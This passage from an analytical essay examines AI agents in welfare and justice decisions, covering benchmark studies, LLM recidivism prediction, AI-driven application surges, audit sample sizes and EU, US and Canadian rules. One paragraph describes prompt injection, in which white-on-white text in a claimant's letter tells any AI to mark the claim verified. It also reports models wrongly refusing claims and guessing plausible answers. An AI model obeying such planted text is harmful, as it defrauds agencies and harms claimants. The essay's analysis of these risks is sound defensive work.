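| How to find errors | Compare scores with later outcomes | Compare each draft or action with the evidence |

The first row describes the agent's greatest potential advantage. COMPAS cannot use a letter from an employer, and Robodebt's averaging could not use the sentence "I only worked from July to December". An agent can read both. If it cites the page, a reviewer can check the claim in seconds, but the citation does not show what the agent left out.

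But reading a long file well is difficult. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on 6,031 notes from 100 cases at a Canadian child-welfare agency. The model classified each note by whether it showed work towards a goal in the family's service plan, such as learning to control anger. A researcher labelled the same notes by hand, consulting agency staff about ambiguous ones.

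| Length of case | Agreement with the researcher | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 38.2% | 13.4% |

False positives, notes that the model wrongly connected to the plan, became more common in longer cases, although the individual notes were about the same length. Long cases tended to change direction. For example, a parent might be placed under house arrest, and the plan to improve family visits would no longer fit. The model often treated notes about the new crisis as progress on the old goal.

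Some of the errors have simple explanations. The model did not recognise that a hospital's initials and a "Form 1" pointed to mental health treatment, and it often couldn't identify which parent a note was about because the researchers had removed names for privacy. It was also a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a leading model from late 2026 would probably do much better. But a stronger model can't settle questions on which the agency has no settled view. Agency staff had to discuss some notes before they could agree, for example on whether a caseworker reluctantly mediating between two parents counts as progress on a plan to find them a mediator.

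The Colorado tool also ran on a model with 8 billion parameters. In both places, sensitive records had to stay on computers that the agency or researchers controlled. Agencies with this restriction may therefore get worse results than tests of the best commercial models suggest. The technology can also do more than these two studies show.

### Applying a rule with exceptions

Benefit rules often have exceptions to their exceptions. The warehouse worker's state might let people who quit for medical reasons collect benefits, unless their employer had offered them lighter work. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on such rules. All three work for Aethis, which sells a competing system. In that system, a language model helps write the rules as code, and ordinary software applies them.

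In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer in 61 of 68 scenarios based on an invented law for certifying spacecraft. All seven mistakes were wrongful refusals. The model was wrong again in all 70 reruns, ten for each of the seven scenarios, so a consistency test would not have detected the mistakes. A prompt that explained the problem reduced the wrongful refusals from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals, so accuracy fell to 65%.

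By April, most of these errors had disappeared and only about 1.5% of the model's answers were wrong, although its name and version had not changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also improved on another set of rules, from 96.6% to 100%, again without a new version. An agency relying on its March tests would not have known that the model had since changed. An unannounced change could just as easily make a model worse on one kind of claim. An agency can avoid this problem by running a model on its own computers, but that model will usually be weaker.

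Aethis's system matched all 225 answers in the company's own test, but it was almost bound to because the answers came from the rules it had encoded. It also beat three language models on 949 legal questions from an outside collection, which is stronger evidence. Where a rule is precise enough to write as code, it makes sense to have an agent read the documents and fixed software apply the rule. For example, the agent can find the date on a doctor's letter, and the software can decide whether that date meets the deadline. The decision can still be wrong if the agent misreads the date or if the code misstates the law, as happened in Robodebt.

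### Guesses and hidden instructions

When an input is missing, a risk tool may fail or use a default value, but a language model may write a plausible answer anyway. For a claimant, a wrong answer can have very different consequences from a response of "not found". The City of Amsterdam tested more than 30 models in Dutch to learn which ones indicate when they cannot answer a question. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that answer more questions correctly are not necessarily better at recognising those they cannot answer. The city's advisers said they could accept a model that failed to answer, as long as it made its limits clear.

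An agent may also confuse the agency's instructions with the contents of a claimant's documents, because a language model receives both as text. A score with fixed inputs doesn't have this weakness. An uploaded letter could contain a line in white type on a white page telling any AI system to mark the claim as verified. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An employer could use the same method against a former worker's claim. The danger is greater if the agent can change a record or approve a payment than if it only writes a summary.

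Some consequential actions are easy to overlook. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) points out that when a system sorts claims for either a quick decision or closer scrutiny, it affects the outcome before any person reviews the case. An agency may say that people make every decision, even though software has already determined who gets an easy approval and who has to find more documents.

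### Language models as predictors of crime

An agency can also use a language model in place of a risk score. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* by giving three models the descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants that Dressel and Farid had shown to members of the public. None predicted rearrest better than COMPAS or the human participants. At best they came within about two percentage points of COMPAS, and they predicted that too many people would reoffend.

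The models agreed with the human participants on 83% to 87% of defendants, but with COMPAS on only 60% to 67%. They seem to judge defendants much as ordinary people do, so a model would be a poor independent check on a person's judgment. Adding a photo, which should not matter, changed the predictions of the two models that could process images, and a blank placeholder had much the same effect as a face. Telling the models to ignore race and other protected characteristics mostly helped GPT-4o, but it made Llama 3.2 predict far fewer rearrests and generally reduced its accuracy.

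These models are two years old, and their weaknesses may not apply to current ones. Later studies suggest that what a model is given to read matters more. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used language models to measure features of written exchanges at a low-security correctional facility. The measurements helped predict who would reoffend, where the usual records were of little use. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) gave a model the standard facts about each defendant to see whether the model's general knowledge would add anything. The model's predictions had no explanatory power beyond that of the existing data. This was a hard test, because the facts in that dataset were poor predictors to begin with.

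A language model can therefore improve a prediction by extracting new information from text. It seems much less able to improve a prediction using only the few facts already in a simple formula. If the model still predicts rearrest, its predictions also have all the flaws of arrests as a measure of crime.

### When claimants have agents too

People assessed by risk scores mostly filled in their own forms. Claimants can now use AI too, which may help those who are entitled to a benefit but find the rules confusing or the process humiliating. This help is still unreliable. *HoosierHelp* (2026) tested seven models on finding social services for simulated users. The models often recommended a plausible service without establishing what the user needed, and did much worse when no service met all of a user's requirements or the requirements contradicted each other.

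When applying becomes easier, agencies also receive more applications. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in 11 countries in which an official or another credible source blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests. In 87% of these cases, people used language models to write legally sophisticated text and did the rest themselves. Agents that navigate government websites on their own do not yet seem to be a significant cause.

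Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. A few of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. There is no evidence that claimants have become more likely to win. In Brazil, some people have used AI to fake medical certificates for disability benefits, but most of the cases in the collection involve people acting in good faith.

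The collection can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and the researchers included only cases that somebody had already attributed to AI. Schmitz and colleagues call the strain moderate so far.

Even a modest increase in applications can create a backlog at an office with no spare capacity. Suppose the office can decide 1,000 claims a week and weekly applications rise from 1,000 to 1,100. After a year, 5,200 more people are waiting, and a new claimant waits more than five weeks longer than before.

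The quickest remedy is to make applying harder again, with fees, limits or in-person appointments. Governments did something like this in 14 of the 84 cases. Such measures work, but they burden poorer people and those who struggle with technology the most. In 21 cases, governments introduced their own AI tools, mostly for a single step such as detecting forged certificates. Redesigning a service to require less text from claimants would help more people, but it can take years.

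A surge may also make an agency's existing tools less accurate. A fraud score trained on letters and forms that people wrote themselves may misjudge agent-written ones, and a change in who applies will change the base rate of fraud. Caseworkers may once have been able to tell from clumsy writing that someone needed help. An agent would remove that clue even when the person still doesn't understand the claim.

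### Is applying a rule a different task?

A defender of agents could reply that we can learn little about them from the failures of COMPAS and Chicago's list. Those tools tried to predict what people would do, which nobody can know. But somebody can check whether a man sent a doctor's letter, and correct an agent that gets it wrong.

This argument is right about accuracy. A better model may well read nearly every letter correctly, but no improvement in software will make rearrest predictable from seven facts. A benefits agent also doesn't have to suspect a person because similar people broke the rules.

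Several of the worst cases did not involve prediction. Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules to facts about the past, and the facts or the rules were wrong. They are closer precedents for a benefits agent than COMPAS is. An agent could have avoided some of their errors by reading people's explanations or asking employers for weekly wages. But under the same instructions, it would still have treated a failure to reply as proof of a debt, and its letters about the debt would have been more convincing.

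The two tasks are also hard to separate in practice. MiDAS's rules required deciding whether someone had meant to deceive the agency, which no document states directly. An agent that calls an explanation "not credible" is estimating something it can't observe, but there is no score or error rate to show that it made an estimate. An agent asked to write a predictive tool may also repeat older mistakes, as the models did when they failed to account for how past interventions affected child-welfare data.

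### Caseworkers' mistakes and the cost of waiting

The second objection is that people also make mistakes, and slow decisions do harm. Magesh and colleagues cite 2017 figures showing that injured American veterans waited an average of five to seven years for a decision on a disability appeal, and an estimate that 7% died while waiting. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments that arrived on time fell from 90% to 52%. Kansas still had a food-aid payment error rate of 7.8% after an improvement, according to *Kansas lowers food assistance error rate but still may face federal penalties* (Chilson, 2026).

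Magesh and colleagues also say that 44% of food-aid denials are incorrect, but that figure is the federal case and procedural error rate, not a rate of wrongful denial. Even so, human casework is often slow and inconsistent, so an agent could improve on it without being perfect. Nevada's contract requires its appeals tool to be right 90% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how often referees are wrong without the tool.

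An average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Twenty caseworkers make different mistakes, so if one misunderstands a claimant, another may not. If one agent handles every claim and can't read a common type of medical letter, it may wrongly refuse everyone who sends one. Such an error can harm far more people than one bad caseworker could before someone finds it. After that, it is easier to correct, because the agency can search for every affected case and reopen them together.

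The argument from delay also depends on which decisions the agent speeds up. A person entitled to benefits gains a great deal from being approved in five minutes instead of five weeks, but if the agent wrongly refuses them that quickly, they still have to wait for an appeal.

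## What should be shown before an agent handles people's cases?

For most of the tools in these cases, journalists, researchers and claimants' lawyers had to prove that something was wrong, often years after an agency started using the tool. Wang and colleagues want to reverse that burden. They argue that a system that bases decisions about people on machine-learning predictions of their future is illegitimate by default, and that whoever builds or uses it should have to justify it first.

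They call this practice predictive optimization. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight with serious consequences, and checked each for seven flaws. They found at least some evidence of every flaw in every system, although the evidence was only partial or circumstantial in more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw. Because the flaws arise from the method itself, they expect new systems to share them and doubt that better engineering can remove them.

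| Flaw | Example | Does it affect an agent that applies rules to known facts? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so extra help would achieve little | Mostly no, because the rule already says what should follow from the facts |
| The target is not what the agency cares about | Rearrest stands in for reoffending | Partly. An agency may judge the agent by its agreement with past decisions, some of which were wrong |
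| New cases differ from the training data | Courts nationwide use a tool built on a small sample from Ohio | Yes. Forms, laws and claimants all change |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | People commit some crimes on the spur of the moment | No, unless the rule depends on something like intent |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Differing base rates make some inequality unavoidable | Partly. An agent could in principle be right about everyone, but it may misread some groups' documents more often |
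| People cannot contest the result | Defendants could not correct the criminal records behind their COMPAS scores | Yes, and good appeals use up some of the savings |
| People adapt to the system | Defendants can guess which answers to COMPAS's attitude questions look best | Yes. Claimants and employers can learn which phrases work |

The presumption of illegitimacy would not cover an agent that only applies rules to known facts. Wang and colleagues exclude software that applies hand-written rules, such as Indiana's welfare eligibility system, though they stress that excluded systems are not all legitimate. Their definition would also exclude Robodebt and MiDAS, so it is a poor guide to which systems need the most proof.

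Their account of how much justification a system needs is more useful here. They ask whether the decision-maker is a public body, whether people can go elsewhere, how severe the consequences are, and whether the system provides opportunities or imposes burdens. A benefits agency is a public body with no competitors, and a wrongful refusal can leave a family without money for food. An agent that refuses claims therefore needs strong evidence to justify its use, whether or not it predicts anything.

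### Should caseworkers have to pass the same test?

One objection is that nobody holds the existing system to this standard. Wang and colleagues themselves say that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased. They add that bureaucratic rules are often crude, and that agencies rarely test whether they work. If only new systems have to be shown to work, agencies can keep using a bad existing one indefinitely.

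Wang and colleagues partly accept this, allowing that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm. The alternatives they suggest include simple formulas that staff can calculate by hand, rules based on broad categories, and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard. A lottery may suit scarce college places, but not a benefit that everyone who qualifies is legally entitled to.

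The objection is a good reason to test caseworkers on the same cases as the agent, not to exempt the agent from testing. The agency has the records needed for the test and can run it before anyone is harmed. The test would often also give the agency its first measurement of how well its caseworkers do.

### Ten requirements

The failures in policing and welfare suggest ten things an agency should be able to show.

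| Requirement | What the agency would show | A failure it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority for every step | Written advice naming the legal power behind each thing the agent does | Robodebt's income averaging |
| Silent running | Results from live cases that staff decided without seeing the agent's output | Cook County's violence flag, whose threshold suited more violent places |
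| A simple baseline | A comparison with a checklist, a short formula or fixed rules | COMPAS, which did about as well as a formula with two inputs |
| Random audits | Checks of cases chosen by lottery, including cases that raised no suspicion | Rotterdam's training data, which made violations look more than twice as common as they were |
| Equal counting of wrongful denials | An error rate that includes people wrongly refused | The SNAP payment error rate, which leaves them out |
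| Human findings before adverse action | An official's record of the facts, based on the original evidence | MiDAS's findings of fraud against people who did not reply |
| Usable notice and appeal | Proof that claimants understand the letter and can dispute it | Michigan's questionnaires, which did not tell people what they had supposedly done |
| Logs and version records | The original documents, every step and draft, and the version of the model | Bristol's missing source code |
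| Retesting after a change | New results whenever the model, the rules or the claimants change | The language model whose error rate moved between March and April under the same name |
| A stopping rule | A limit set in advance, and an official with the power and duty to enforce it | Chicago's list, which lasted until its grant ran out |

Legal advice on the agent as a whole may miss a problem with one step. In the earlier example of the injured warehouse worker, the law might allow software to do everything up to drafting the finding but require an official to make the decision stated in the notice.

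Before staff see any of its output, the agent should run silently on real claims as they arrive. Caseworkers decide the claims as usual, and examiners later check both sets of results against the original evidence without knowing which are the agent's. Amsterdam's pilot found problems this way that laboratory tests had missed. But a silent run cannot show how staff will react to the agent's drafts or how claimants will react to its letters. A second stage could measure both by showing staff the drafts only in even-numbered cases, the split used in Dane County.

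Counting wrongful denials can make an apparent improvement look like a decline. In the earlier SNAP example, the state cut its error rate from 7.0% to 5.8%, but the eligible households it refused lost about $3.5 million a month in benefits. If the state had counted that sum along with its remaining $5.5 million in overpayments, its error rate would have been about 9.5%.

Human findings are the most expensive item on the list. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims a week and refuses a fifth of them. If an official spends half an hour on the evidence in each refusal, that takes 100 hours a week, or about three full-time jobs. Some agencies may not have the staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes that assessment to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP. An office that short of staff could still have caseworkers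 handle the refusals and let the agent approve clear claims, with random audits to catch mistakes. A wrong approval costs the government money, but it doesn't deny an eligible person benefits.

An agency can test a notice before sending it. If 20 claimants read a draft and only eight can explain what the agency believes and how to dispute it, the agency should rewrite the notice. Wang and colleagues also want people to be able to see the data about them and have a workable way to correct it. None of the eight systems they studied seemed to offer enough access or correction. For debts, a usable appeal also requires the agency to hold off collecting money until the dispute ends. Michigan collected money from Grant Bauserman while his dispute was still open.

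To detect a change in the model, an agency could keep several hundred old cases for which examiners have agreed on the correct answers, and run the agent on them every week. If the agent usually gets five wrong and one week gets 15 wrong, the agency should stop sending the agent's output to staff until somebody knows why. The agency should keep the cases secret from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the agent to pass.

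A stopping rule might end the trial if the agent wrongly refuses more people than caseworkers do. The agency should set the rule before it budgets for any savings.

### How many cases does a trial need?

Suppose an agency wants to show that its agent would wrongly deny fewer than 1% of claims. Examiners audit a random sample and find no wrongful denials. If the true rate were 1%, each audited claim would have a 99% chance of being free of one, and the chance of finding none in n claims would be 0.99ⁿ. The agency wants that chance to be 5% or less:

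0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 clean cases for 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives the approximate limit, which is 1% for 300 cases and 0.1% for 3,000.

Requiring a trial with no errors would reject many good agents. An agent that wrongly denies only 0.3% of claims has a 41% chance of making no errors in 299 cases. With a larger trial, an agent can make a few errors and the results can still support the same conclusion.

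| Wrongful denials allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.3% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 71% |
| 4 | 913 | 86% |

The agency has to choose a row before it starts. If it begins with 299 cases, finds an error and then adds cases until the numbers look acceptable, it no longer has 95% confidence.

It also has to specify whether the 1% is a share of all claims or only of refusals. If the agent would refuse a fifth of all claims, wrongly denying 1% of claims means that 5% of refusals are wrong. An agency that wants fewer than 1% of refusals to be wrong needs to audit 299 refusals, either by drawing about 1,500 claims at random or by sampling refusals separately.

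A low overall rate of wrongful denials can hide a high rate in a small group. If one claimant in ten needs an interpreter, a sample of 299 claimants will include about 30 of them. Finding no wrongful denials among those 30 shows only that the group's rate is probably below 9.5%. To show a rate below 1%, the agency needs 299 claimants from the group, which would take a random sample of almost 3,000 claims. Sampling each group separately makes more sense.

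For five groups, that comes to 1,495 cases. Even then, each group's result has up to a 5% chance of being wrongly reassuring, and these chances add up across groups. Keeping the combined chance below 5% takes 459 clean cases in each group, or 2,295 in all. At two hours per audit, that is about 4,600 hours of work, which may be more than a small agency can do. States that buy the same product could share a large trial, and each could then run a smaller one to check whether its own claims differ.

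These calculations assume that the examiners notice every wrongful denial. If they notice only 80%, the agency needs 373 clean cases instead of 299. The audited claims must also resemble future ones, and the model must stay the same.

### Could a benchmark replace the trial?

Suppliers often support their products with results from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, draws on public administration research to propose six criteria for a useful benchmark. The tasks should be realistic, depend on one another like the steps of a real process, and come from public-sector work or work under similar rules. The results should cover overall performance, cost, and fairness between groups.

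The requirement to test a whole process reflects past failures. Rystrøm and colleagues note that studies of the Dutch benefits scandal and MiDAS often criticise designers for focusing on the decision and neglecting the steps before and after it. A benchmark that gave an agent a clean summary of the warehouse worker's claim would leave out the unreadable photo that caused his wrongful refusal.

Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to screen more than 1,300 papers and found 518 that presented benchmarks for agents. Of these, 308 were realistic, 94 of those 308 also tested a connected process, and eight of those 94 also concerned the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness. The eight covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, but not welfare benefits.

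The count of eight may be too low, because in a check, the language model was less likely than human labellers to classify a benchmark as relevant to the public sector. But only 1.9% of the 518 papers reported fairness, and only one reported both fairness and cost, so at most one could have met all six criteria.

An agency can use a benchmark to decide which agents are worth a trial. But even a benchmark that met all six criteria might combine wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals into a single accuracy figure, and it cannot show how an agent would handle the agency's own letters, databases and staff.

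### The European Union's rules

The strictest EU rule bans the use of AI systems to assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the ban took effect in February 2025. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. It concerns predictions about individuals, so it would not cover maps like PredPol's. A reoffending score that does not rely solely on profiling is legal but counts as high-risk.

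The Act also treats systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim them, as high-risk. An agent that drafts refusals would probably belong in this category. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out what an agency using such a system must do:

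- assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, including who might be harmed and how they can complain;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

These duties match several of the ten requirements, but they do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date, 16 months later than originally planned. For systems already in use by that date, public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. An agency could therefore introduce a benefits agent in 2026 and run it for more than three years before these duties applied. General data protection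 and discrimination law would still apply, as it did to the Dutch tax authority.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes a heavier burden than expected to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the regulation's amendments are mostly cosmetic and have only provided more time.

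One amendment to the Act should make group audits easier. An agency often can't tell whether an agent treats ethnic groups or disabled people fairly without data on ethnicity or health, which European privacy law tightly restricts. The amendment lets agencies that use high-risk systems process such data, under strict safeguards, when they need it to find and correct bias, though it doesn't require them to check for bias. Previously, only the companies supplying those systems had this permission.

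Another weakness of the Act is that suppliers of benefits systems assess their own compliance, with no outside body involved. They must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but an agency may not know that a supplier has altered the model. Six months of logs is also too short for benefits cases. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years, and someone accused years after a claim would need a record of what the agent had read and done. It would be sensible to keep logs for as long as the agency can reopen a case or the claimant can challenge it.

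### American and Canadian rules

In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office sets the rules for federal agencies. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. These rules are similar to several of the ten requirements, and they took effect sooner than the European ones.

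How much must be shown depends largely on whether the agent counts as high-impact, the category that requires extra scrutiny. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's human resources agency thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside that category. A benefits agency could similarly argue that its agent only drafts findings and an official decides. Anthropic's coin-toss experiment gives a reason to doubt that argument, because the experts made the final choices and the agent still swayed most of them.

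Agencies can also grant exemptions. Under a new policy, the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, even for prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). The department includes the Border Patrol, whose software flags drivers' journeys. Waivers may be reasonable in an emergency, but safeguards are less reliable when one official can lift them all.

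Records may be incomplete too. Under new National Archives guidance, using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026). An agency should therefore decide, before an agent handles its first claim, to keep the agent's logs and drafts, though keeping every AI search would serve little purpose.

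Neither the federal memo nor the Agriculture Department's guidance on AI in SNAP binds state agencies, which make most decisions about food aid and unemployment benefits.

Canada has had comparable rules since 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The safeguards increase with the stakes, and a person must make the final decision when the impact is high. This suits agents well, since software that searches a policy manual needs much less proof that it works than software that refuses a claim. Like the American memo, the directive applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't cover provincial ones, including those responsible for child welfare.

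Britain and the Netherlands publish official records of government algorithms. These records help outsiders learn that a tool exists, but they may not contain the evidence needed to judge the tool. DWP's record, for example, leaves out the threshold.

Little public evidence shows how well agencies follow any of these rules. Some safeguards were never put into practice, like the Avon and Somerset ethics group, which never met. A regulator could check compliance more easily if agencies had to publish their trial and audit results, including how many people were wrongly refused. None of these rules sets a maximum for that number, so an agency can meet its formal obligations without knowing how many people its agent has wrongly refused.
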